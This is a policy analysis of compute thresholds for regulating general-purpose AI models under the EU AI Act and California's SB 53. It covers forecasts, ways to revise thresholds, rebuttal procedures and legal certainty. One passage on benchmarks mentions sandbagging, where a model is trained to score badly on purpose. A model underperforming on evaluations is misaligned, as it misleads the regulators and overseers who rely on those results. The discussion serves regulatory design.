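Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 figure is 61 in the low scenario and 528 in the high one. The two forecasts roughly agree for the end of 2026, but they are not independent because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

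Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This was a fairly easy test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Erben and colleagues' projections show how wide the uncertainty can be. They range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026.

The number of models a regulator would have to supervise differs from these totals. Some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and a video generator may not count as a general-purpose model. But companies that modify existing models can become providers themselves, and the forecasts leave them out.

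Epoch AI's tests of its own estimates also give some idea of what a threshold misses. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, and it checked this method on models whose compute is known. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-v2 used 1.0 × 10^24, and the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. The method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the Qwen gap could be ordinary error. The DeepSeek-v2 gap is larger and fits the company's reputation for efficient training.

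Counting rules can also leave out compute. The model in the earlier reinforcement-learning example is below 10^25 if the developer counts only updates, but above it if the developer counts every rollout. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), who doubt whether compute is a good proxy for risk, describe a different problem with distillation in their CERRE paper, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a small model distilled from a large one belongs to the large model's lifecycle if the same provider distills it, but not if another company does. Two very similar small models could therefore have different legal status, although both might inherit many of the large model's risks.

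Lowering the compute threshold would cover more capable models but also more weak ones, and raising it would do the opposite. Inflection-2, a 2023 model, was trained with about 10^25 operations, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which is far more capable. Any threshold low enough to cover R1 would also cover Inflection-2.

### The Joint Research Centre study's adjustment framework

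Erben and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for keeping the EU number current. They begin with three aims:

- **Coverage.** The threshold should pick out a set number of the most compute-intensive models in each period. They suggest the top 10 to 20, though a market analysis would have to settle the figure.
- **Stability.** The number should work until the next review, so regulators need to allow for growth in advance. For a six-month period, the study allows for a doubling.
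- **Capacity.** The regulator should have enough staff to assess the models it covers.

At each review, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and how much more efficient training has become. Evidence on efficiency is the hardest to get, because researchers would need to train large models with and without a particular technique, which is extremely expensive. One question in the study is whether the authorities could fund a few targeted experiments.

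Regulators would also use the results of risk assessments to decide whether to change the threshold. If the models they examine repeatedly turn out to pose little risk, the threshold is probably too low and should go up. If dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models, the study recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other legal tools, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models.

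The study compares three ways of organizing the decision. An automatic threshold would follow the largest training runs without a new decision, but it would not account for efficiency and would make planning harder. Reviews at fixed dates would leave time for consultation, and companies would know when to expect a change, although they could time their training around the reviews. Continuous assessment by a permanent expert body would be the fastest to respond, but it would need more staff and could surprise developers. Companies could try to influence any of the three by choosing what to disclose and when.

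The study's executive summary recommends that the enforcement authority conduct reviews twice a year, with advice from technical experts. The authority could call an extra review after an unexpected development. The main text leans toward continuous assessment by a dedicated body, because its staff would build expertise that a committee that meets occasionally lacks. The two approaches can be combined, with the body collecting evidence all year and proposing changes on fixed dates. To limit surprises, the study also suggests minimum periods between changes and non-binding forecasts of future thresholds.

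The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't fit the EU's procedure. If a delegated act takes nine months, the Commission would start a second review before the result of the first applied. A number based on evidence from January 2027 would apply from October 2027 until the next one replaced it in April 2028. By then the largest training runs would be about 7.5 times as large as when the evidence was collected, far more than the doubling the study allows for. A yearly review that set several future values in one act would suit the procedure better.

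The recommended 10^26 threshold would also meet the study's target only briefly. The medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast imply about 17 new models above that level in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028.

Erben and colleagues identify two developments that could undermine the plan. Efficiency could improve faster than training runs grow, in which case regulators would have to lower the threshold and perhaps exempt models built before a certain date. Or developers could stop training larger base models and improve existing ones with little compute, which would make compute useless as an early warning. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of the second development in 2025. GPT-5 may be an early case, since Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected the next flagship to be larger again.

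### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

A law could define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run to date. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator would set the number every three months. A model trained in that period would fall under the rule if it used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run as of the start of the period. They forecast that this would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, while the number of models above any fixed threshold would keep rising.

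At the beginning of 2025, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5.0 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Such a threshold would have been a tenth of that, 5.0 × 10^24, or half the EU figure. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26, so the next quarterly threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, about nine times the previous one. A developer with a model of 2 × 10^25 would have had duties in January but not in April, even though the model hadn't changed.

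A single company can therefore have a large effect on the threshold. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, six reach the threshold of 4.6 × 10^25. Without Grok-3, the largest model would be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, and the threshold would fall to 1.5 × 10^25. Eighteen of the remaining 24 models would be above it.

Developers may be unable to tell whether they are above the threshold, because it depends on how much compute a rival used, which the rival keeps secret. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. If the threshold were a tenth of that model's compute, it could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, and a developer that had used exactly 10^25 could not know whether the rule applied to it.

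A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish only the threshold, but anyone could then multiply it by ten to learn how much compute the leading company had used. Rounding the threshold would partly hide that figure, but a company could still report a huge training run to raise the threshold and exempt its smaller models. Erben and colleagues see this as one of the risks of automatic thresholds.

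The law would also have to say which date determines the threshold for a training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer commits its chips between a few days and two weeks before pre-training, and that the training takes two to six months. A six-month run would span at least one quarterly change. Using the threshold in force when training starts would let the developer know at the outset whether the run will exceed it, provided the developer can forecast the run's total compute.

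Regulators could avoid depending on one company by tying the threshold to the general growth trend, which Erben and colleagues mention as a sturdier alternative. For example, a threshold of 10^26 in January 2027 could rise to 2.2 × 10^26 in July and 5 × 10^26 in January 2028. Every developer could calculate the threshold years ahead. But if growth slowed to 3.6 times a year, the largest runs would grow about 13-fold in two years while the threshold rose 25-fold, so the rule would cover fewer models than intended.

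All these versions assume that a model is risky because it is near the frontier. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from how close a model is to the frontier. A relative threshold works best for giving regulators an early look at new capabilities.

### Relative tests already in EU law

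The AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. The compute threshold for presuming that a model has those capabilities stays at 10^25 floating-point operations, so it falls further behind the definition.

The definition is hard to apply, so it doesn't replace a threshold. It doesn't specify which models to compare against, or how to judge a model that is better at mathematics but worse at biology. On a strict reading, only a handful of models would qualify at any time.

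The Commission's guidelines have a second relative rule, for companies that modify someone else's model. As an indicative criterion, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. That threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 to train, and 10^23 for a model trained with 3 × 10^23.

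This test adjusts automatically as base models grow, but it can treat the same amount of compute differently. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to improve Llama and stay below the one-third limit, while a company that used the same amount to train a new model would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The fraction may also be too high for reinforcement learning. Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 took about 20% of the pre-training compute and made it much more capable, but an outside company that had done this would have stayed below the limit.

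If the modifier does not know the original total either, the guidelines instead use one-third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 if it is not. So even this relative rule depends on fixed numbers that someone has to keep up to date. Meyers and colleagues add that the test works only if someone can identify the modification and verify how much compute it took.

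### Correcting the classification of individual models

The Commission can correct both errors without changing the threshold by accepting a provider's rebuttal under Article 52(2) or by designating a model under Annex XIII.

Rebuttal should become easier over time for a model of a given size, since the definition compares it with ever more advanced models. This is less certain because, as Meyers and colleagues point out, under Article 52(2) providers should succeed only "exceptionally". Since models can enter the class more easily than they can leave it, they infer that the legislature worried more about missing a dangerous model than about covering a harmless one. If dozens of ordinary models exceed 10^25, the Commission would have to accept rebuttals routinely, which is hard to reconcile with "exceptionally".

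Timing is also a problem, because providers have to submit their arguments with the notification, which Erben and colleagues would place just before pre-training, when no one can test the model. The provider could compare its planned design with existing models, but test results would come months later. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

Designation can cover an efficient model such as R1 without also covering every older model of the same size. But the Commission first has to notice the model. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists that can alert the Commission. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, a check that would have flagged DeepSeek-v2. But with an average error of 2.2 times, this check would also lead regulators to spend time on models that turned out to be unremarkable.

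The Commission must then gather evidence and reach a decision it can defend in court. During that time, the model may be on the market without the extra duties. A designated provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

This would take roughly 11 staff in 2027 if the provider of every new model above 10^25 filed a rebuttal and each case took three specialists four weeks. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 40 such models, which would require 480 weeks of work, and the estimate assumes each person works 44 weeks a year. At a threshold of 10^26, there would be about 23 new models, and about six people could do the work. Designations would add to this work, and each would probably take longer because the provider has no reason to help.

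Meyers and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect the number of providers to stay manageable and think the AI Office will have less need for a simple numerical threshold as it gains experience. They contrast this with EU merger control, where numerical thresholds stay useful because many companies across many industries merge. Epoch AI's list offers some support for their view, since its 33 models came from only 12 developers. An office that already knows a company's models can assess the next one faster. But several of the efficient models that a threshold misses are likely to come from developers the office has not dealt with before.

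Case-by-case decisions therefore work well for a few unusual models, but badly when the threshold is wrong for most models. The Commission would have to repeat the work for every release, whereas one delegated act could remove the older models from the presumption together.

California has no equivalent of either procedure, so only the Legislature can correct a misclassification there.

### Proposals to replace or supplement compute

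The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific basis, and that a fixed number would soon be obsolete. She also objected that the rules didn't explain how to handle newer model designs and ignored data quality and better training techniques.

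Erben and colleagues accept many of these points but still defend compute as a first filter. They answer that:

- the Commission can designate capable small models individually
- choosing the top 10 to 20 models gives the number a clear rationale
- counting chip time works for any model design
- regulators can reflect better data and techniques in later thresholds
- continuous assessment keeps the threshold from becoming obsolete

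The reply about model design has held up fairly well, since the Thomson developers counted their chip time even for reinforcement learning. The other replies depend more on what regulators do. Designation helps only if the Commission uses it, and continuous assessment only if the resulting decisions take effect in time.

Erben and colleagues give a weaker reason for leaving inference out of the count, which is that companies downstream of the developer would apply inference techniques. But OpenAI built long reasoning into o1 and ran the model itself, so the developer can be responsible for both. Ansari considers training thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine but insufficient as a system of governance, and wants separate rules for inference.

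In November 2025, after the growth of reasoning models, Meyers and colleagues argued that a simple proxy leads companies and officials to argue about the number instead of the risk, and encourages companies to game the proxy. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, were among the project's supporters, though the paper says they aren't responsible for its contents. Large cloud and AI companies have an interest in this question, but the argument doesn't depend on who paid for the project.

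One alternative they mention is the number of users, which is easier to measure than compute and doesn't depend on how developers train. They also consider it much harder to game. User numbers are clearly relevant to some risks, such as a fault that affects millions of customers at once, but less relevant to the risk that one person uses a model to design a weapon. User numbers also become available too late for duties that apply during training, and nobody can count everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The Commission can already consider registered users when it designates a model, which seems a better use for the figure.

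A threshold based on training cost would be closer to the present rule. Erben and colleagues prefer to count compute because a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Regulators would therefore have to adjust a cost threshold for falling hardware prices as well as better algorithms. They would also have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count toward the cost.

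Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but their results depend on how the tester words the questions, and a developer can train a model to score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The study suggests combining many tests into one score to make the result more reliable. This would not remove the developer's incentive to make the model score badly, and it would still require a finished model.

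For that reason, benchmarks work better as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. A developer could notify the regulator when it commits enough compute to cross the threshold, and the regulator could decide which duties continue once test results are available. The regulator could also use the same tests to apply the rules to models that used less compute. Then a threshold that was out of date by a factor of three would mostly cause unnecessary notifications, as long as the regulator also tested models below it.

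## Legal certainty when the counting rule can change

A company that reserves chips in January for a model it will finish in September can't be sure the rule it planned around will still apply when training ends. If a revised threshold takes effect in June, the company will already have spent most of its budget and can't easily switch to a smaller model.

Legal certainty requires that people can know in advance what a rule requires of them, but it does not prevent the rule from changing. Whether a change is compatible with legal certainty depends largely on whether the new rule applies only to what a company does next or also penalizes what it has already done.

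Mistakes have become more expensive since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher of the two applies, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with global turnover above €500 million.

### Three changes in the middle of a run

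Suppose a developer starts pre-training on March 1 and plans to begin reinforcement learning in July and release the model in October. It expects to use 8.8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 1.0 × 10^24 for updates and the rollouts it trains on. It will also use 0.75 × 10^24 on rollouts that it discards and does not count. Its estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, so it does not notify the Commission. In each case below, a change applies from June 1.

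In the first case, the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24. By June 1 the developer has already used about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, so the model meets the new threshold on the day it applies. The developer must notify the Commission by June 15, giving its estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it reached that figure. If the delegated act was final well before June 1, the two-week notification period arguably began earlier, when the developer first knew that its model would meet the new threshold.

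The heavier duties also begin on June 1. The developer can still test the model before release, but it can't go back and improve the model's protection against theft during the spring. It should not be fined for gaps in that protection, because the security duty did not apply to it then.

The lower threshold would also cover a model that the company trained with 7 × 10^24 operations and released a year earlier. Article 51 makes no exception for models already on the market, and EU courts normally apply a new rule to the future effects of an existing situation. When the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, the legislature gave providers of models already on the market until August 2, 2027 to comply. If a lower threshold applied from October 2027, the fast case in the EU timetable, that extension would already have ended, and providers of even the oldest models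 would get no extra time.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. The developer does not have to tell the state that a model has crossed the compute threshold. If the Legislature lowered the threshold, a model released earlier would need no report until the company substantially modified it. But the company would immediately become a frontier developer and would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

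In the second case, the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26. The change doesn't affect the developer above, but it does affect a competitor that notified the Commission in January of a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. The presumption ends on June 1, but the competitor's model could still belong to the systemic-risk class if it matches the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it. The Act has no procedure for withdrawing a notification, so the competitor would be wise to get written confirmation from the AI Office before it stops testing.

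A company that failed to notify in January, hoping for a higher threshold, would have a weaker position. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles offenders to a lighter penalty if the law later introduces one. But in *Paoletti*, a 2016 case about smuggling Romanians into Italy before Romania joined the EU, the Court of Justice held that Romania's accession did not erase the offense. Raising a threshold to keep up with technology looks similar, since it doesn't imply that the old duty was a mistake.

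Raising a threshold can also take rights away. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. If the Legislature raised the compute threshold above the amount their employer had used, those employees could lose that protection for later disclosures.

In the third case, the threshold stays at 10^25, but the Commission revises its guidelines to count discarded rollouts. The developer's total becomes about 1.06 × 10^25, so it would have to notify by June 15 unless it changes its plans. Because reinforcement learning has not begun, the developer could still generate a third fewer rollouts and finish just below the threshold, but by September it would no longer have that option.

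It is harder to say whether this revision of the guidelines affects models already on the market. Guidelines cannot amend Article 51, so lawyers can dispute whether the rule has changed. If the Court of Justice later ruled that training compute includes discarded rollouts, its reading would normally apply from the date the Act began to apply. A model released a year before the ruling could then turn out to have been above the threshold all along. A delegated act that widened the count, by contrast, would normally apply only from its own starting date, assuming it did not alter an essential element of the Act.

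### How far EU law protects past conduct

EU law protects companies in three overlapping ways. Rules that carry penalties must be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions. Authorities may not punish conduct under a rule that took effect after the conduct occurred. And a person can sometimes hold an authority to an assurance it gave, which EU lawyers call a legitimate expectation.

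None of these principles is absolute. Under a judgment in the legal database Lexploria, a law is clear enough if people can tell from its wording, with the help of court rulings if necessary, what would make them liable, even if they can't predict the penalty with absolute certainty. According to Nordic Procurement Enforcement's *Legitimate expectations*, a legitimate expectation arises only if the authority has given precise, unconditional and consistent information from an authorized and reliable source.

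The closest precedent for a change in guidelines is the Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). The Commission had fined makers of insulated heating pipes for running a cartel in the 1990s. It calculated the fines with a method it had published only after the cartel and the companies' hearings were over. The new method started from fixed amounts set by how serious the infringement was, such as more than 20 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) for a very serious one. The companies said that the Commission had previously based fines on sales of the product concerned, and that they had relied on this when they decided to cooperate.

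The lower court had held that guidelines were not part of the legal framework for fines, so new guidelines could not be retroactive law. The Court of Justice rejected that reasoning because an authority that publishes guidelines limits its own discretion and cannot depart from them in a way that breaches equal treatment or legitimate expectations. The Court therefore treated the guidelines as "law" under the ban on retroactive penalties.

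The companies still lost, because the change had been reasonably foreseeable. The Commission had always been free to raise fines within the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover, and businesses are expected to take particular care over legal risks. The companies also could not have a legitimate expectation that the Commission would keep the same method of calculating fines.

A provider accused of undercounting its compute would have a better argument than the cartel members, because a revised counting method could determine whether it had broken the law at all. The cartel members' conduct was illegal under either fining method, and only the size of the fine changed. In the same judgment, the Court said that the ban on retroactive penalties can prevent an authority from applying a new interpretation of an offense if no one could reasonably have foreseen that interpretation.

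The judgment also discusses *Ferriere San Carlo* (1987), in which the Commission had for two years tolerated deliveries above a steel quota. The Court found that the Commission could not fine a company for continuing such deliveries without first warning it that they would no longer be tolerated. In *Dansk Rørindustri* the Court refused to extend this rule to fines for cartels. The rule could still help a provider if the AI Office knowingly accepted compute counts that left out discarded rollouts for several years and then imposed a fine without warning.

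### Relying on the 2025 guidelines after a revision

The protection a provider gets from the July 2025 guidelines depends on which part it followed. The clearest case is the compute used to train a reward model, which the guidelines exclude from the count. If the Commission later removed that exclusion, it would have great difficulty fining a provider for having relied on it. The Commission may fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and a provider that followed the Commission's own published method was hardly negligent.

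The provider could not expect the exclusion to last, though, because the European Commission has warned that its list may change. The exact wording of such documents matters. The Commission wrote in its leniency notice, which offered lower fines to companies that reported cartels, that the notice would create legitimate expectations, and the Court held the Commission to that. The compute guidelines contain no such promise. The accompanying announcement, the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), describes their aim as legal certainty, but that aim is not a commitment to keep them unchanged.

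A provider that left discarded rollouts out of its compute count could rely much less on the guidelines. The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but the better reading already includes them, and a careful lawyer would have seen the risk. The Commission could argue that a revision only made explicit what the text already implied.

The 30% margin of error falls between these two. A provider that honestly estimated 9.8 × 10^24 in 2026 should not be fined merely because the Commission reduced the margin to 10% in 2027. The provider would probably have to recalculate if the model were still on the market, and the two-week notification period might start once it had a new figure.

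The April 2025 working paper gives companies that rely on it almost no protection. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, two companies had relied on a draft of the leniency notice that was more generous than the final version. The Court of Justice held that they could not do so, because the text was clearly a draft. Private legal advice does not reliably protect companies either. In *Schenker*, a 2013 cartel case, the Court held that a company could not avoid a fine on the ground that its lawyers, or a national authority, had wrongly considered its conduct lawful.

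Providers also don't know yet how strictly the Commission will use its new power. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promises a "constructive dialogue" with providers, while a group of researchers and civil-society organizations urges the Commission to use its powers early. Under either approach, a provider that had explained its treatment of rollouts to the AI Office before training would be better placed than one that had not.

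### American limits on changing the definition

American law deals with the same problem through several doctrines. At the federal level, Congress may delegate rulemaking to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely struck down a law under this test, and in 2025 it upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. California's courts apply a similar test under the state constitution. The Legislature must settle the fundamental policy itself and give the agency adequate direction to carry it out.

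A power to rewrite SB 53's definitions would probably survive a legal challenge. The Legislature has already decided to regulate frontier developers, and the factors it gave the Department of Technology could guide an agency just as well. A bill that told an agency only to cover "dangerous" models would be easier to challenge. The proposed power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which appears in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), might also be easier to challenge, because how much of that use to permit is a much larger policy choice than where to set a compute threshold.

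The constitutional right to due process requires fair notice, which limits penalties for past conduct. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had decided only after the programs aired that a single swear word or a brief moment of nudity could break the rules. Unlike the pipe makers, the broadcasters won, largely because the regulator had changed what was forbidden. A developer penalized for leaving rollouts out of its compute count before anyone had said they counted would make the same argument.

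This argument would be weaker if the Legislature called its amendment a clarification. California's courts presume that a new statute applies only to future events, but they may apply it to earlier events if it merely clarifies existing law. SB 53 already counts computing used for reinforcement learning, so legislators could plausibly say that the count had always included discarded rollouts, although a court would decide that for itself.

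For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view can still persuade them. If Congress has expressly authorized an agency to define a term, courts check that the agency stayed within that authority and gave good reasons.

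The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule less than three months after *Loper Bright*. Under that decision, a court would have decided for itself whether the Defense Production Act allowed the department to demand regular reports from AI developers. The decision would matter much less for a future federal law that explicitly told an agency to set and update a compute threshold.

*Loper Bright* would hardly matter in California, because it interprets the federal law on administrative procedure. State courts follow their own precedent, mainly *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). They give an agency's informal reading of a statute only as much weight as the circumstances justify, but they defer much more to regulations adopted under a delegated power to make law. If the Legislature gave an agency power to define "frontier model", a court would ask mainly whether the regulation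 was within that power and reasonably necessary.

The state's rulemaking procedure would probably cause such an agency more trouble than any of these doctrines. The agency would have to publish the proposal, accept comments for at least 45 days and respond to them. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, can reject one that the affected companies could not easily understand. A regulation that repeated "reinforcement learning" without saying whether discarded rollouts count might well fail that test. The agency could not avoid the procedure by announcing a general rule in a memo, because California courts treat such a rule as an invalid "underground regulation".

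### The case for a fixed rule

Defenders of fixed rules can argue that a power to revise the rules makes planning harder even before anyone uses it. Suppose a company fears that the Commission will halve the EU threshold. To be sure of staying below it, the company would have to keep its training compute under half the current threshold, even if the cut never came.

A fixed rule is also harder to adjust in favor of particular companies. If an agency can change which developers are covered every year, every developer near the threshold will lobby it, and those with the most lawyers will have the most influence. If only the legislature can change the threshold, it has to do so in public and answer for the result. Stability also makes it easier for different governments to use the same rule. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that Illinois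 adopted the 10^26 figure in July 2026, joining California and New York. If a California agency changed the rule on its own, the three states would no longer share a standard.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the concept of "systemic risk" makes lawmakers' uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. The standard for high-impact capabilities moves whenever the leading models improve. The 10^25 threshold is based on observations of past models, and any revision will be too. A provider can predict the procedure for changing the rule but not the content of the new rule. Carey adds that the threshold does not identify which harms the law is meant to prevent, leaving much of that decision to the companies that help write the code of practice.

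The article gets some technical details wrong (it describes FLOP as a measure of speed), but its argument does not depend on them. The argument is most convincing about the capability standard, which a developer can't apply before training, and less so about the threshold, which today gives most developers a clear answer. A company planning 10^24 operations knows that it is well below the threshold, even if it doesn't know what systemic risk means.

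### The case for a rule that can change

A precise but outdated threshold gives companies certainty while singling out the wrong models. Everyone can tell that a weak model above 10^25 triggers the presumption and that a much better one below it does not. That certainty helps both developers plan, but it does little for the people the law is meant to protect. It also lets developers see exactly which kinds of computing to move outside the count.

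A rule's meaning can change even if its text doesn't. If officials can't openly amend a rule that no longer works, they are likely to stretch its existing wording or deal with models one by one. Both are harder for a company to predict than a new number with a start date. The third case above shows the danger, since a court's reading of an old text can apply further back in time than an amendment.

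Carey accepts part of this argument and doesn't favor leaving AI unregulated. He cites EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which let small fish escape so that stocks could recover. Scientists later questioned the approach, because removing the largest fish left a poorer genetic stock. The rule was easy to measure and follow, but it may have protected the wrong fish. Carey concludes that detailed rules keep regulators from adapting, but companies can't plan under open-ended ones.

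For compute, the argument for a changeable rule seems stronger, provided that changes are not retroactive. Developers need to know how compute will be counted for the model they are about to train. That usually requires the rule to stay the same for several months, while training methods can change a great deal within a few years. However, defenders of fixed rules are right that if officials keep discussing their power to change the rule but never use it, they create uncertainty for companies without giving them a better rule.

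### Safeguards for runs already under way

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by controlling how a change takes effect. The existing laws have only some of the possible safeguards:

| Safeguard | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change | Normally three months, while Parliament and Council may object | Ordinary bills take effect on the next January 1 | Depends on the amending law |
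| Changes apply only to later runs | No | No | No |
| Published worked examples | Yes, but none on rollouts | No | No |
| Fixed review dates | No | Every year | Yearly report from 2028 |
| Advance rulings | Only in part | No | No |

The notice in the first row is mostly a by-product of the legislative process. Pre-training alone can take up to six months, so even the full three months' notice in the EU would not protect a developer that had just started pre-training. The Commission could write a later starting date into the delegated act, and Article 51(3) does not appear to prevent this.

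Applying a change only to later runs would protect developers best, but lawmakers would have to define when a run begins. They could use the date in the Commission's guidelines, the start of the "large pre-training run", which excludes small experiments. But the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after that date as part of the same model, so a company could keep adding reinforcement learning to an old base model and remain subject to the old rule for years. Limiting the protection to perhaps 12 months would prevent that. SB 1047 would have protected developers in a smaller way, by valuing a model's training at the market prices on the day training began.

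A higher threshold can apply immediately because it relieves companies of duties, but a lower one should normally take effect after a delay. That delay is hard to justify if the threshold is being lowered because of a newly discovered danger. In that case, the Commission could designate the few dangerous models individually and give the rest more time.

Worked examples are easy to write and would settle most of the doubts about how to count rollouts. The Commission could add one in which a developer generates 128 answers to each prompt, trains on 32 and counts all 128. An example also makes later enforcement fairer, because a provider that ignored it could hardly say it had no warning. However, officials can write examples only for methods they know about.

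With fixed review dates, such as California's, companies know when a change might come. The Commission could go further by announcing that no lower threshold would apply before a certain date. If the announcement were precise and unconditional, providers might be able to hold the Commission to it.

The EU procedure for rebutting the presumption is the closest thing to an advance ruling. If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, the provider can see a draft decision, consult the file and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the heavier duties end, but it can reopen the decision if important facts change. The procedure offers limited certainty because the duties continue while the provider waits, and only a provider that has notified can use it. A company that only wants to know whether its rollouts count toward training compute has to ask the AI Office informally,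 and it may not be able to rely on the answer.

EU customs law has a better model. An importer can ask in advance how customs officers will classify a product, and the answer generally binds the officers for three years. If a rule change ends the ruling early, the importer may be allowed to use it for up to six more months on contracts it had already signed. A compute ruling could work similarly. The developer would describe its planned training run, and the AI Office would confirm what counts. If the rule then changed, the developer could finish a run under the old rule if it had already reserved the chips. The AI Office would need enough staff to answer requests quickly, and it would have to limit each ruling to the plan the developer described.
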